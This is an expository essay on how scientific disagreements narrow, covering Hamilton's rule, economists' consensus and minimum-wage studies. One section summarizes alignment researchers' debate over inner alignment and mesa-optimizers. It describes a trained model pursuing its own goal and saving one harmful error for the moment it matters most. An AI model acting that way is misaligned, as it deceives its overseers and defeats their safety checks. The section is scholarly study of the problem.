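Even when an author has been clear, other people can use the model carelessly. *Chameleons* (Pfleiderer, 2020), by a finance professor at Stanford, describes models whose assumptions have a dubious connection to the real world but whose conclusions people apply to it without enough scrutiny. *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014) quotes an earlier draft of Pfleiderer's paper on how a chameleon develops. It begins as a "bookshelf" model, which someone may have built only to see what follows from certain assumptions. Later writers then shorten "Q shows that X follows from these assumptions" to "Q shows that X".

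Suppose a theorist assumes that customers will accept low interest on safe deposits and that banks can remove all the risk from their lending. Under these assumptions, a bank should fund itself almost entirely with deposits, since they are cheap and the bank can't fail. A lobbyist then tells a legislator that, according to research, high debt is best for banks. When a critic points out that banks do fail, the lobbyist replies that every model simplifies and that, as Milton Friedman argued in 1953, a model should be judged by its predictions, not its assumptions. If the critic asks for evidence, the lobbyist says that the model is only a theory and that nobody has refuted it yet. After the critic leaves, the lobbyist goes back to presenting the model as a guide to policy.

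Pfleiderer rejects both replies. He wants people to check a model against what they already know before they apply it, and everyone knows that banks fail. Friedman's view has some merit, since Schelling's unrealistic model of housing still showed what is possible, but the lobbyist's claim is about actual banks. A dispute over a chameleon model can go on indefinitely, because the defender retreats to the weak claim whenever the critic attacks the strong one.

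### The kin selection dispute

Worker ants raise the queen's offspring and usually have none of their own. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton explained how such altruism could evolve. A gene for helping relatives spreads if

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is ½, so giving up one offspring is worth it if a sibling gains more than two. Hamilton also defined an individual's *inclusive fitness*. It is roughly the offspring the individual would have had without its neighbours' help or harm, plus the effects of its own behaviour on others' offspring, weighted by *r*.

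*The evolution of eusociality* (Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson, 2010), published in *Nature*, attacked inclusive fitness theory. (Eusocial species are those, like ants and termites, in which some members give up breeding to help others breed.) It drew attention partly because E. O. Wilson had once been one of the theory's main champions. *Evaluating inclusive fitness* (Woodford, 2019) reports that 137 biologists signed one of the replies, and that there was still no consensus nine years later.

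Some defenders call inclusive fitness theory as general as natural selection itself, and there is a version of Hamilton's rule for which this is nearly true. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, sets out the method. Let *p* measure how strongly an individual's genes dispose it to help, *q* the same for its partner, and *w* its number of offspring. Then use least squares to fit

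*w* = constant − *cp* + *bq* + error.

If offspring inherit *p* unchanged, the average *p* rises whenever individuals with a higher *p* tend to have more offspring, which means that the covariance of *w* and *p* is positive. By the fitted equation,

Cov(*w*, *p*) = −*c* Var(*p*) + *b* Cov(*q*, *p*) = (*rb* − *c*) Var(*p*),

where *r* is Cov(*q*, *p*)/Var(*p*). The error term drops out because least squares makes it uncorrelated with *p*. So helping spreads exactly when *rb* > *c*, whatever the animals are doing.

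The rule is this general because it assumes almost nothing. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, compares it to the statement that a candidate wins a US presidential election if and only if they get more than 269 electoral votes, which doesn't help anyone forecast an election. A biologist can calculate *b* and *c* only after counting the offspring, and by then it is clear whether the trait has spread. The values of *b* and *c* also don't have to measure real benefits and costs. Nowak's side imagined a gene that makes animals seek out successful companions but has no effect on anyone's number of offspring. The calculation gives a positive *b*, although nobody has benefited.

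Birch accepts all this but still thinks the rule is useful for sorting explanations. If a trait reduces its bearer's own offspring and spreads anyway, the explanation must involve either benefits to related individuals or some process other than selection between organisms. For the imaginary gene, *rb* equals *c*, so the rule correctly implies that selection won't spread it. He points out that no counterexample can refute the rule, because all sides agree that its mathematics is correct. A critic would have to show that another way of dividing up the causes is more useful.

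In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, Levin and Grafen (2019) adopted Birch's position. They grant that it is hard to show in a fully general model that selection maximizes inclusive fitness, but they keep the concept because they think social biology would be nearly impossible without it. This is good evidence that the dispute narrowed, since Grafen is one of inclusive fitness theory's leading defenders.

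The quarrel was also about the word "drive". Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson had written that relatedness "does not drive the evolution of eusociality". David Queller and two colleagues answered with models in which lower relatedness made eusociality harder to evolve. In *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution of Eusociality*, Nowak and Allen (2015) replied that Queller and his colleagues had misread the sentence. They argued that thousands of species raise their young in a way that could lead to eusociality, all with the same relatedness, but only a few became eusocial, so relatedness can't explain which ones did.

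Queller, Rong and Liao (2015) replied in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?* that if the sentence meant only that, then "we are in happy agreement". They asked why the other side would not say plainly that high relatedness is crucial. They also pointed out that the same argument works against any cause. A biologist who held everything except relatedness constant could conclude that nothing except relatedness drives eusociality. Both sides can be right here, because a factor can be necessary without explaining why outcomes differ. Every house fire needs oxygen, but oxygen doesn't explain why one house burned down and the one next door didn't. The two sides also disagreed about biology. Nowak and Allen objected that in one of Queller's models, mothers lay most of their eggs in other mothers' nests when relatedness is below a half, which they found hard to imagine in nature.

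The economist Matthijs van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, offers a way to resolve the debate. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line gives a different rule with extra terms, and every such rule is as correct and as general as the usual one. In one simulation, an individual's offspring depended on the square of *p* and not on *p* itself, so the true linear effect was 0. Fitting a straight line gave an estimate of 0.984, yet the equation for the change in *p* still balanced exactly. Since the rules are equally general, biologists have to choose between them by asking which statistical model suits the animals they are studying.

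Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, reviewed 94 studies of group selection, the idea that altruism can spread because groups with more altruists do better than other groups. Theorists can often translate a model of group selection into one of kin selection and back. Of the 68 studies that discuss whether the two are equivalent, 12 affirm it without qualification and 3 deny it. The other 53 hold that it depends on the case, or that models with equivalent mathematics can still explain different things. Martins classified all the studies, so another reader might count a little differently. Few of these researchers still argue about whether the translation works, and the dispute has moved to what each kind of model explains.

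In November 2026, Wild and West were still arguing in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* over how to read Hamilton's 1964 definition of inclusive fitness. Hamilton said that the calculation should exclude whatever an individual owes to its social environment. Fromhage and Jennions had taken this to cover all help from others. In a species that breeds in pairs, one animal might have two offspring but be unable to have any without its partner's help. On Fromhage and Jennions's reading, neither offspring counts, so the breeder's inclusive fitness is zero and every animal should prefer to be the helper. They rightly called this absurd and proposed a replacement definition that counts the offspring.

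Wild and West reply that Hamilton meant to remove only the ways in which an individual's social environment differs from the average. Under this reading, an animal that helps instead of breeding loses 2 offspring and gains 2*r*, a net loss unless the partners are clones. They show that this reading gives sensible answers, but what Hamilton meant can't be proved mathematically. Their best evidence is that biologists have long done the calculation this way.

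### When should alignment researchers formalize?

In 2021 alignment researchers discussed whether formalizing an idea early prevents this kind of mismatch or causes it. One of the ideas was inner alignment, the problem of making a trained model's goal match the objective it was trained on. Training searches an enormous space of possible models for one that scores well on that objective, but the model it finds may have a different goal. Researchers call a model that searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own a mesa-optimizer. They often compare training to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants and produced people who use contraception.

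In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), Abram Demski, then at MIRI, wanted a formal statement of the inner alignment problem because the informal arguments had misled people. Analogies like the one with evolution were meant only to show that the problem could arise, but he kept meeting researchers who treated them as the problem itself. One thought that systems trained only to predict text were safe because they aren't selected for pursuing goals, as animals are. Another assumed that a mesa-optimizer must be more complex than a harmless predictor, since it needs a goal and a way of planning as well as a model of the world, so training that favours simplicity would eliminate it. But anything that predicts what people write already has to represent goals and planning, so it may need little extra to have its own. For Demski, the problem is that nobody has an argument that rules out mesa-optimizers,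 and finding a flaw in one account of how they arise doesn't provide one.

Demski proposed using definitions that deliberately cover too much, which he called "tight". For instance, a researcher could ignore goals and treat any harmful behaviour after training as an ordinary error of generalization. A strong enough guarantee against errors would also rule out the dangerous ones. The formal statement would still differ from the original question, but only by covering more, which does no harm. However, the guarantee would have to be very strong. Proving that errors are rare would not be enough, because a mesa-optimizer could save its one error for the moment when it mattered most. Demski admitted that he had not yet produced a formal problem, only gestured at "a cloud of possible formal versions".

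A few months later Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who had trained in theoretical computer science, warned against formalizing too eagerly. He wrote that when an informal argument fails, researchers are relieved to get back to equations, and they rush out a definition, explore its properties, and forget to check whether it fits the idea. He said he had done this himself with goal-directedness until another researcher, John Wentworth, pointed it out. He also thought that mathematicians' taste for elegance and generality leads people to prefer a neat definition to an accurate one. He recommended returning regularly to the uses that made the idea worth defining. Wentworth added that he generally wanted at least three such uses, as different from each other as possible.

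Demski and Shimi disagree less than this suggests. Demski wanted each formal definition to come with an explanation of how it connects to the informal idea. Shimi called formalization an invaluable tool. He aimed his warning at people with a background like his own and urged philosophers and social scientists to build more models.

Much of the discussion under Demski's post was about what "inner alignment" means. Wentworth argued that most supposed inner problems are really outer ones, meaning that the designers haven't correctly specified what they want. If a system learns to classify images from "true" and "false" labels, swapping the labels in the formula that scores its answers has the same effect as swapping them in the training data. He said it therefore makes no sense to blame the objective in one case and something else in the other. In his view, if the objective and the data are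 both right, the only inner problem left is that a hostile part of the model might exploit any imperfections in the search.

Demski replied that a problem can be both inner and outer. He also thought training usually lacks the information to score candidates properly, so how it fills the gaps matters too. He then wrote out both positions and named a crux for each. His own crux was whether getting the objective right would also get rid of mesa-optimizers. Wentworth called this a good summary and said he was still "some combination of confused and unconvinced". They had worked out exactly where they disagreed, but the disagreement was about how to divide up the problem, and neither had yet proved anything about mesa-optimizers. Another commenter complained that the field had avoided getting bogged down in defining intelligence but had got bogged down in defining this.

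Alex Turner, whose theorems about "power" raise a similar question about what the word means, later doubted that dividing alignment into inner and outer problems was worthwhile. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley summarized his essay in *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023). The usual plan is to capture what we want in an objective, train the AI on it, and get the AI to care about nothing else. Turner argued that each of these steps involves either a serious difficulty that researchers could avoid or an assumption they don't need. If he is right, researchers don't need to solve the inner alignment problem, even if they can define it perfectly.

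## Agreement that comes from training, journals and shared methods

Alignment researchers could not agree on what "inner alignment" meant, whereas number theorists have long agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis is. This may be because number theory is far more mathematical. In 1967 the sociologist Norman Storer defined a science as "hard" to the degree that it uses mathematics. According to Wikipedia's *Hard and soft science*, he thought that people in harder fields organize their knowledge better and detect errors more easily, but that newcomers find these fields more difficult to learn. If mathematics produces agreement, researchers in more mathematical fields should agree more. By most measures they do, but something else could explain both the mathematics and the agreement.

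### Do more mathematical fields agree more?

In 1983 the sociologist Stephen Cole compared disciplines and found a clear difference only in their textbooks. Physics textbooks changed little, while textbooks in the softer sciences relied on more recent work. At the research frontier, where scientists judge new work, he found physicists about as divided as anyone else. Some of his evidence came from a study in which he and two colleagues sent 150 US National Science Foundation grant proposals in chemistry, economics and solid-state physics to a second set of reviewers. The new scores would have reversed about a quarter of the original decisions, with little difference between the fields.

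The sociologist Lowell Hargens reached a different conclusion in 1988 by comparing how often journals reject papers. Anderson reported in *Getting Science Papers Published* that chemists, astronomers and physicists had a far better chance of acceptance than anthropologists, psychologists and sociologists. In 1976, for example, the *American Sociological Review* rejected more than 500 of about 600 manuscripts. Disagreement between reviewers could produce this pattern. Suppose each of two reviewers likes 60 per cent of the papers, and the editor accepts only those that both like. The editor will accept 60 per cent if the reviewers always agree, but only 36 per cent if their opinions are unrelated.

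Hargens found that rejection rates hardly changed when submissions rose or fell, which suggests that a shortage of space doesn't explain the high rates at social science journals. Cole and his colleagues replied that other differences between fields explained the rates, and that reviewers' assessments would be a better measure of agreement. Editors' policies are one such difference. An article in *Physics Today* (1971) suggested that editors of low-rejection journals, such as the *Physical Review*, would rather print an occasional weak paper than miss an important one. So a physics journal can publish a paper that few physicists find persuasive.

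Later researchers counted features of the papers themselves. Fanelli and Glänzel (2013), in *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences*, examined nearly 29,000 papers published at the start of 2012 in twelve disciplines. They reasoned that researchers who agree on the basics have less to explain and defend, so their papers should be shorter and cite fewer books and more recent work. Two papers on the same well-defined problem should also share several references, even if neither author knew of the other's work. Most of these measures changed gradually from the physical sciences through biology to the social sciences, as predicted. Fanelli and Glänzel attribute this pattern to the subject matter, because particles are simpler than societies and easier to isolate, so physicists can settle more of their arguments by experiment.

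They also answer the objection that sociologists may just learn to write long papers. They argue that many disciplines envy physics, so everyone would have copied the physicists if these were only habits, and that no single author controls which references a whole field shares. The second argument is better, but a few powerful editors could also get everyone to cite the same papers.

Evans, Gomez and McFarland (2016), in *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text*, used the titles and abstracts of about 168,000 articles to measure how far each of eight disciplines concentrates on the same words. If *p* is the share of all the text that a given word makes up, and *V* is the number of different words, their consensus score is

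1 − (−Σ *p* log *p*) / log *V*.

The score is 0 if a discipline uses every word equally often, and it approaches 1 as a few words dominate. A language of four words, used 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent of the time, scores about 0.32. The natural sciences scored higher than the social sciences, and economics and psychology scored higher than sociology and political science. But people can share a vocabulary and still disagree. Both sides of the capital controversy wrote constantly about capital, techniques and the interest rate, so this method would probably have given them a high score for consensus.

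In *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature* (2021), Lamers, Boyack and colleagues searched about four million articles for sentences that cite other work and contain phrases such as "no consensus". They kept only the phrases that proved reliable when they checked samples by hand. The table gives the share of citing sentences that signalled disagreement.

| Field | Share of citing sentences |
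|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | 0.61% |
| Biomedical and health sciences | 0.41% |
| Life and earth sciences | 0.29% |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 0.15% |
| Mathematics and computer science | 0.06% |

The tenfold gap between the top and bottom fields is partly artificial, because political scientists write about politicians' debates as well as their own. The order of the fields stayed the same when Lamers and colleagues included less reliable phrases.

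Researchers in the most mathematical fields do seem to disagree least, but some findings don't fit the idea that mathematics is the reason. Within the physical sciences, Lamers and colleagues found above-average disagreement in parts of astronomy and in superconductivity research, both thoroughly mathematical. Disagreement was also relatively common among earth scientists who study the distant past. Astronomers and palaeontologists both have limited access to what they study, but only astronomers use much mathematics.

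Economics is another awkward case. In *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, Fanelli (2010) counted how often papers that tested a hypothesis reported support for it, and treated a higher rate as a sign that researchers have more freedom to find what they expect. The odds of a positive result were about five times as high in economics and business as in space science. Economics and business had about the same odds as psychology, which uses less mathematics.

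### Consensus from instruments

In 1994 the sociologist Randall Collins proposed that research technology explains why natural scientists since the seventeenth century have agreed so quickly about established results, while earlier scholars who also observed nature went on arguing. His explanation doesn't depend on mathematics. Scientists inherit an instrument, modify it, and use it to produce phenomena nobody has seen before. Galileo improved a Dutch spyglass and found moons around Jupiter, and later astronomers with better telescopes found moons around Saturn. When discoveries come this easily, scientists gain more prestige by making new ones than by disputing old ones. In Evans and colleagues' account of Collins's view, agreement and discovery then reinforce each other, because scientists who have stopped arguing about past results have more time to make discoveries.

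If Collins is right, natural scientists reach consensus partly by dropping disputes. This is less worrying than it sounds, because someone who builds an instrument or experiment on an old result will probably run into trouble if the result is wrong.

Collins thought that social scientists lacked a line of instruments that reliably produced new phenomena, and he doubted that they would reach much consensus without one. He did not think that they were short of data or scientific method, or that political controversy was their main handicap. He saw some hope in technologies for studying face-to-face interaction and in artificial intelligence.

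Evans and colleagues' results mostly fit this theory. They measured discovery by how many words entered and left a discipline's vocabulary from one three-year period to the next. Disciplines with more consensus tended to have faster turnover, but the sample included only eight disciplines, and economics was an exception. Economists had more consensus than sociologists but slower turnover, and their central vocabulary was more stable than biologists'.

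Economists use algebra to derive new results by changing an assumption in an inherited model, so it could be called their research technology. But a new theorem can't surprise them in the way that Jupiter's moons surprised astronomers, because it only reveals what the assumptions already implied. If economists agree more than sociologists without discovering things faster, some of their agreement must come from elsewhere.

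### How economists train and hire

Fourcade, Ollion and Algan (2015), in *The Superiority of Economists*, look for the source of economists' agreement in how the profession works. American PhD students in economics learn much the same principles and techniques wherever they study, and a 1990 survey found the programmes "amazingly similar". Even graduate courses rely on textbooks, usually written by professors at elite departments. Those departments also strongly influence who gets jobs elsewhere. Economists mostly cite other economists. In 1997, 81 per cent of the citations in economics journals were to other work in economics, compared with 59 per cent within political science and 52 per cent within sociology.

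The sociologist Michèle Lamont studied panels that award fellowships across several disciplines. She found that economists applied more uniform standards than most other panellists and were more likely to stick together. Bruegel's *The superiority of economists* reports that Paul Krugman described the profession as very hierarchical, with widespread agreement about what good work is.

Fourcade and colleagues note that this pattern could mean more consensus or more control, and that each can strengthen the other. Editors who share a standard can enforce it, and young economists who need to publish will learn it. Crooked Timber's *Economists aren't superior just because* (2014) reports one possible sign of control, which is that University of Chicago authors fill nearly 10 per cent of the pages of the *Journal of Political Economy*, a journal the university publishes. That figure alone doesn't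 prove favouritism, because Chicago has one of the strongest economics departments in the world.

Economists outside the mainstream have lost ground in ways that don't require anyone to refute them. In 2003 the University of Notre Dame split its economics department into a new one for mainstream economists and a separate one for most of the dissenters, which it closed in 2010. A hiring committee can unintentionally have a similar effect if it counts only articles in leading journals that seldom print dissenting work. Selection can also start earlier, during training. Hodgson complains that mathematics has swamped the curriculum at leading universities. A student who dislikes formal models may leave the field before submitting anything to a journal.

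People also drop out of particular arguments. *Who said or what said?* (Javdani and Chang, 2023) quotes a 2006 interview with David Card, who had found that raising the minimum wage had little effect on employment. He said he had since stayed away from the subject partly because the work "cost me a lot of friends". The paper also cites an American Economic Association survey in which a quarter of economists reported unfair treatment because of their research topics or political views. These are the economists' own accounts, and some may have mistaken fair criticism for unfair treatment.

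### Persuasion or replacement?

If a profession replaces its dissenters, its members will come to agree even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 50 of 100 economists accept a claim, and that 75 of 100 accept it twenty years later. Half of the original economists have retired by then, and 25 of the 50 who remain accepted the claim at the start. If those same 25 are the only ones of the 50 who accept it now, all 50 newcomers must accept it, and the whole increase comes from replacement. If 40 of the 50 now accept it, at least 15 people have changed their minds. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with an ordinary opinion survey, because they don't question the same people twice.

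Even when agreement grows because newcomers replace older researchers, it can still reflect good arguments, since the newcomers may have heard both sides and found one more convincing. A researcher could test this by following students from before they enter the profession. If those who reject the claim leave more often than equally able students who accept it, selection is contributing to the agreement. The researcher could also ask people who understand the evidence but whose careers don't depend on the field, such as statisticians, whether they accept the claim.

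Another test is what happens when a powerful scientist dies. Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues reported in 2019 on the subfields of eminent life scientists who had died prematurely. The scientists' former collaborators published less there afterwards, while outsiders who had never worked with them published more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. It seems that outsiders with good ideas had been reluctant or unable to challenge the leading figure.

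Written concessions are the clearest sign of persuasion. By that standard, Levhari and Samuelson were persuaded when they withdrew their theorem about reswitching. Joan Robinson's followers later became scarce in economics departments, but that is much weaker evidence of persuasion, because most of them never said they had been wrong.

### Does it matter who said it?

Javdani and Chang tested whether economists judge a statement separately from its author. In 2017 and 2018, 2,425 economists in 19 countries rated the same fifteen statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For each statement, some participants saw the name of a mainstream author, some saw a less mainstream one, and some saw no name. For instance, a passage about the hurdles women face in economics appeared under the name of either Carmen Reinhart, a mainstream economist, or Diane Elson, who is further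 to the left.

The average rating was 3.6 with a mainstream name, 0.26 lower with a less mainstream name and 0.41 lower with no name. Yet 82 per cent of the participants said that people should reject an argument only for its substance.

An author's name can be legitimate evidence, since it makes sense to give a vague statement the benefit of the doubt if its author has usually been right. Javdani and Chang reply that a real difference in reliability should affect all readers equally, but the size of the effect depended on the reader's politics. Most of the less mainstream authors were further left than the authors they replaced. Changing the name lowered agreement by 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) among economists on the far left, and by 0.36 among those on the far right. This is good evidence that politics mattered, although economists with different politics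 may sincerely disagree about whose work is reliable.

Ideology doesn't easily explain why agreement was lowest when there was no name. Participants seem to have deferred a little to any prominent scholar, including ones they disagreed with. However, those who saw no names had first read a note saying that the researchers had removed the names so that participants would judge only the content, and this note may have made them stricter.

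Economists who specialize in mathematical and quantitative methods were no better at ignoring the author's name. Changing it lowered their agreement by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 for the whole sample. The effect was 0.33 for macroeconomists and only 0.11 for economists who work on the history of economic thought, methodology or dissenting approaches. Daily work with equations doesn't seem to stop people from judging prose by its author. The experiment included no theorems, so it doesn't show whether they would judge a proof the same way. Javdani and Chang roughly estimate that only 15 per cent of the economists invited took part.

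### What equations do to readers

Equations also affect who reads an argument. In 2012 the biologists Tim Fawcett and Andrew Higginson counted the equations in 649 papers that leading journals of ecology and evolution had published in 1998. For each additional equation per page, a paper received 28 per cent fewer citations. The drop was 35 per cent for citations from non-theoretical papers, but theorists tended to cite long papers with many equations more often. Equations in an appendix did not reduce citations.

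Several biologists and mathematicians replied in the same journal. Fernandes objected that a correlation doesn't show that the equations were to blame. (Papers with many equations might, for example, deal with narrower subjects.) Nakul Chitnis and Thomas Smith blamed biologists' poor grasp of mathematics. Fawcett and Higginson answered that theorists should explain their equations more fully, not leave them out. In 2016 they reported a similar pattern in a leading physics journal. Physicists know plenty of mathematics, so poor training can't be the whole explanation. *Shedding light on the 'dark side' of phylogenetic comparative methods*, a guide to statistical methods for comparing species, cites Fawcett and Higginson's result but notes that text could rarely replace the equations in that literature.

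Other readers are too easily impressed by equations. Also in 2012, the Swedish mathematician Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two research summaries. He had added a sentence to one of them, chosen at random, with an equation from an unrelated paper that made no sense there. People with degrees in the humanities, social sciences and education tended to rate the summary with the equation higher, while people trained in mathematics, science or technology did not.

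The two findings are compatible. A reader who can't follow a paper's equations may admire the paper or ignore it, but can't check its argument. In a field with many such readers, equations reduce the number of people who can object to an argument. The field may then look more united, although fewer of its members have judged the argument for themselves.

Defenders of mathematics can reply that it makes arguments much easier to check for everyone who learns it. The economist Edward Lazear, whom Fourcade and colleagues quote, credits the success of economics to a "rigorous language" that lets people state complicated ideas simply. The uniform training that looks like control to outsiders also lets any economist with a PhD read another's proof. When Luigi Pasinetti produced a counterexample to Levhari's theorem, Samuelson conceded, even though he was probably the most influential economist in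 America and Pasinetti had no power over his career. If the dispute had been in prose, Samuelson could have replied that Pasinetti had misunderstood him.

Mathematics offers an even stronger example. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a lecturer at the University of New Hampshire who had published very little, submitted a proof to the *Annals of Mathematics* that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. The journal accepted it within weeks. An unknown economist with a new explanation of recessions could not expect such quick acceptance, because no referee could establish in a few weeks that the explanation was right.

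This defence applies only to people who have learned the language, and Fawcett and Higginson's results suggest that many researchers avoid papers that use it heavily. Their finding about appendices suggests an easy compromise, in which an author explains the argument in words for most readers and puts the equations in an appendix for anyone who wants to check them.

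## How data changed what economists agree on

A referee can check a proof in weeks, but economists need evidence to find out whether a theory is true of the world. Milton Friedman expected evidence to end many of their arguments. In the 1953 essay where he said that people should judge a model by its predictions, he also argued that most policy disputes come from different predictions rather than different values, so research could narrow or even eliminate them. One of his examples was the minimum wage, as McKenzie (2025) recounts in *Was Friedman Wrong about the Minimum Wage?* Friedman thought that supporters and opponents both wanted everyone to earn a living wage but disagreed about whether a legal minimum would help.

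### Two models of an employer

In the competitive model, an employer can hire as many people as it likes at the going wage, and keeps hiring until the next worker would bring in less than that wage. If a restaurant pays $10 an hour and its tenth worker brings in $10.20 an hour, it lets that worker go when the law raises the minimum wage to $10.50. The increase also raises costs for the restaurant and its competitors, so they all charge more and sell fewer meals.

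The other model, called monopsony, describes an employer with power over wages, perhaps because there are few other employers nearby. Joan Robinson worked it out in 1933, twenty years before she attacked the aggregate production function. Suppose the restaurant can attract nine workers at $9.50 an hour, ten at $10 and eleven at $10.50, must pay them all the same, and takes in $15 an hour from each one's work. Hiring the tenth raises the hourly wage bill by $14.50, from $85.50 to $100, so it is worth doing. Hiring an eleventh would add $15.50, so the restaurant stops at ten. If the law sets a minimum wage of $10.50, the restaurant must pay the first ten that much anyway, so an eleventh adds only $10.50 to the bill and the restaurant hires one. Raising the minimum further, up to $15, would attract still more workers. Above $15, the restaurant would lose money on every worker.

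A minimum wage can destroy jobs or create them, depending on how much power employers have over wages. Economists had known this for sixty years by the 1990s, and most still expected job losses. But they could use the models to work out what evidence to look for. If restaurants have this power and a higher minimum leads them to hire more people, they will together serve more meals and have to charge less to sell them. Someone who observed both jobs and prices could therefore check whether the model with employer power fit better than the one without it.

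### New Jersey and Pennsylvania

On April 1, 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 an hour to $5.05, while neighbouring Pennsylvania stayed at $4.25. For *Minimum Wages and Employment*, Card and Krueger (1994) surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states shortly before the increase and again about eight months after it. When 39 restaurants didn't respond the second time, an interviewer drove to each one to see whether it had closed. The table gives the average number of workers per restaurant, counting each part-time worker as half a worker.

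| State | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.4 | 21.0 | +0.6 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.3 | 21.2 | −2.1 |

New Jersey's restaurants gained an average of 2.76 workers relative to Pennsylvania's (the figures in the table are rounded). This comparison, called a difference-in-differences, uses Pennsylvania to estimate what would have happened in New Jersey without the minimum wage increase. Most of the relative gain comes from the fall in Pennsylvania, so the result depends on assuming that New Jersey's restaurants would otherwise have shrunk too. Card and Krueger checked this assumption with New Jersey restaurants that already paid $5 or more and so had little reason to respond to the law. Those restaurants shrank by an average of 2.16 workers, about as much as Pennsylvania's.

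Card and Krueger calculated from earlier research that New Jersey's restaurants should have lost between 0.4 and 1 worker each. Their results ruled out the upper end of that range, but some versions of the analysis were compatible with a small loss.

The data did not fit the employer-power model either. Meal prices before sales tax rose about 4 per cent faster in New Jersey than in Pennsylvania, whereas that model predicts a fall. Neither simple model is consistent with a rise in both jobs and prices. Card and Krueger suggested that restaurants might have changed the quality of service, for example by shortening queues. They also found that restaurants that paid staff a bonus for recruiting new workers, and so were presumably short of labour, had not grown faster than the rest. They had not asked how many workers quit, which would have been a more direct test of employers' power.

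David Neumark and William Wascher doubted the data that Card and Krueger had collected by telephoning restaurant managers. In *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*, they compared it with payroll records from 230 restaurants in the same chains. Changes in employment varied three times as much in the telephone data as in the payroll data, which suggests that many managers had guessed. Card and Krueger had themselves estimated, from 11 restaurants they accidentally interviewed twice, that about 30 per cent of the variation in their employment figures was error. For comparable restaurants, the telephone data implied that New Jersey's employment had risen by 17.6 per cent relative to Pennsylvania's, while the payroll data implied that it had fallen by 4.6 per cent.

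The payroll records also had a weakness, because the Employment Policies Institute, a group close to the restaurant industry, had collected some of them. The Economic Policy Institute (1996), a different group close to the unions, objected that only this sample showed clear job losses, and that the Employment Policies Institute had not disclosed how it chose the restaurants. Card and Krueger (1998), in *A Reanalysis of the Effect of the New Jersey Minimum Wage Increase*, then found that trends in the payroll sample depended on whether a firm had reported its figures weekly, fortnightly or monthly. After they allowed for this, hours had grown equally in both states. Government payroll data, which covered many more restaurants, also showed New Jersey doing no worse than Pennsylvania. The exchange left little support for either the large job gain or the job loss.

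### Counting jobs at each wage

One state's experience might be a fluke, so it helps to look at many. In *The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs*, Cengiz, Dube and colleagues (2019) studied 138 state increases between 1979 and 2016 by counting how many jobs paid each wage. When a state raises its minimum from $8 to $9, jobs that pay $8.50 should disappear, either because employers cut them or because they now pay $9 or a little more. If 100 jobs disappear below the new minimum and 98 appear at or just above it, the state has lost two jobs. Cengiz and colleagues found that over five years, the number of jobs paying up to $4 below the new minimum fell by about as much as the number paying up to $5 above it rose. They also found some evidence of job losses in industries whose products compete with goods made elsewhere.

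Cengiz and colleagues also used this approach to test other researchers' methods. A $9 minimum wage is unlikely to eliminate many jobs that pay $40, so a study that finds such losses has probably picked up the effect of something else, such as a local recession. They showed that some conventional studies had this problem.

Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, applied one of Cengiz and colleagues' own methods to nearly the same data and concluded that minimum wages do reduce employment. The results differ partly because Cengiz and colleagues had divided the number of jobs in a state by its current population. If a state has a million residents and 600,000 jobs, and both numbers fall by 1 per cent, that ratio stays the same although 6,000 jobs have gone. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez found that population tends to fall after a minimum-wage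 increase, so they used measures that a falling population can't affect. They also counted jobs at every wage, because a restaurant that closes dismisses its well-paid manager too.

The right denominator depends on why the people left. City Journal's *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* (2026) explains that if they left for unrelated reasons, the minimum wage isn't to blame for the jobs that went with them. If they left because work had become harder to find, dividing by population hides part of the damage. The article adds that the new results are sensitive to how much weight California and New York receive, and that some of the declines may have started before the minimum wage increases. It roughly summarizes the new estimates as a loss of about 1 per cent of jobs. That would be a large effect, because if one job in ten pays close to the minimum and most of the losses are among those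 jobs, nearly a tenth of them would be lost.

Both sides now accept the method, so the dispute has narrowed to who leaves a state and why. Researchers can answer that question with data, unlike the question of how much weight to give future generations.

The two sides may also be averaging over minimum wage increases that have different effects. In the employer-power model, a modest increase creates jobs and a large enough one destroys them. *The Heterogeneous Effects of Large and Small Minimum Wage Changes* (2026) fits this pattern. The researchers partly committed to a method in advance, so they had less freedom to pick a result they liked. They found that large increases between 2011 and 2019 cut the working week of people with little education and experience by just under an hour, while small increases had no detectable effect. But *Minimum Wage Effects and Monopsony Explanations* (2023)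 found a small rise in fast-food employment after the minimum wage nearly doubled.

### How opinion moved

In 1976 J. R. Kearl and three colleagues asked American economists whether "a minimum wage increases unemployment among young and unskilled workers". According to Econlib, 90 per cent of the 211 who responded agreed, either outright or with provisos. Later researchers have repeated the question about once a decade. *Consensus among economists 2020* (Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez, 2021) compares the answers from 1990 onwards, leaving out 1976 because that survey chose its sample differently.

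| Survey | Agree | Agree with provisos | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 62.8% | 19.6% | 17.6% |
| 2000 | 45.6% | 27.9% | 26.5% |
| 2011 | 40.0% | 34.5% | 25.5% |
| 2020–21 | 29.8% | 35.1% | 35.0% |

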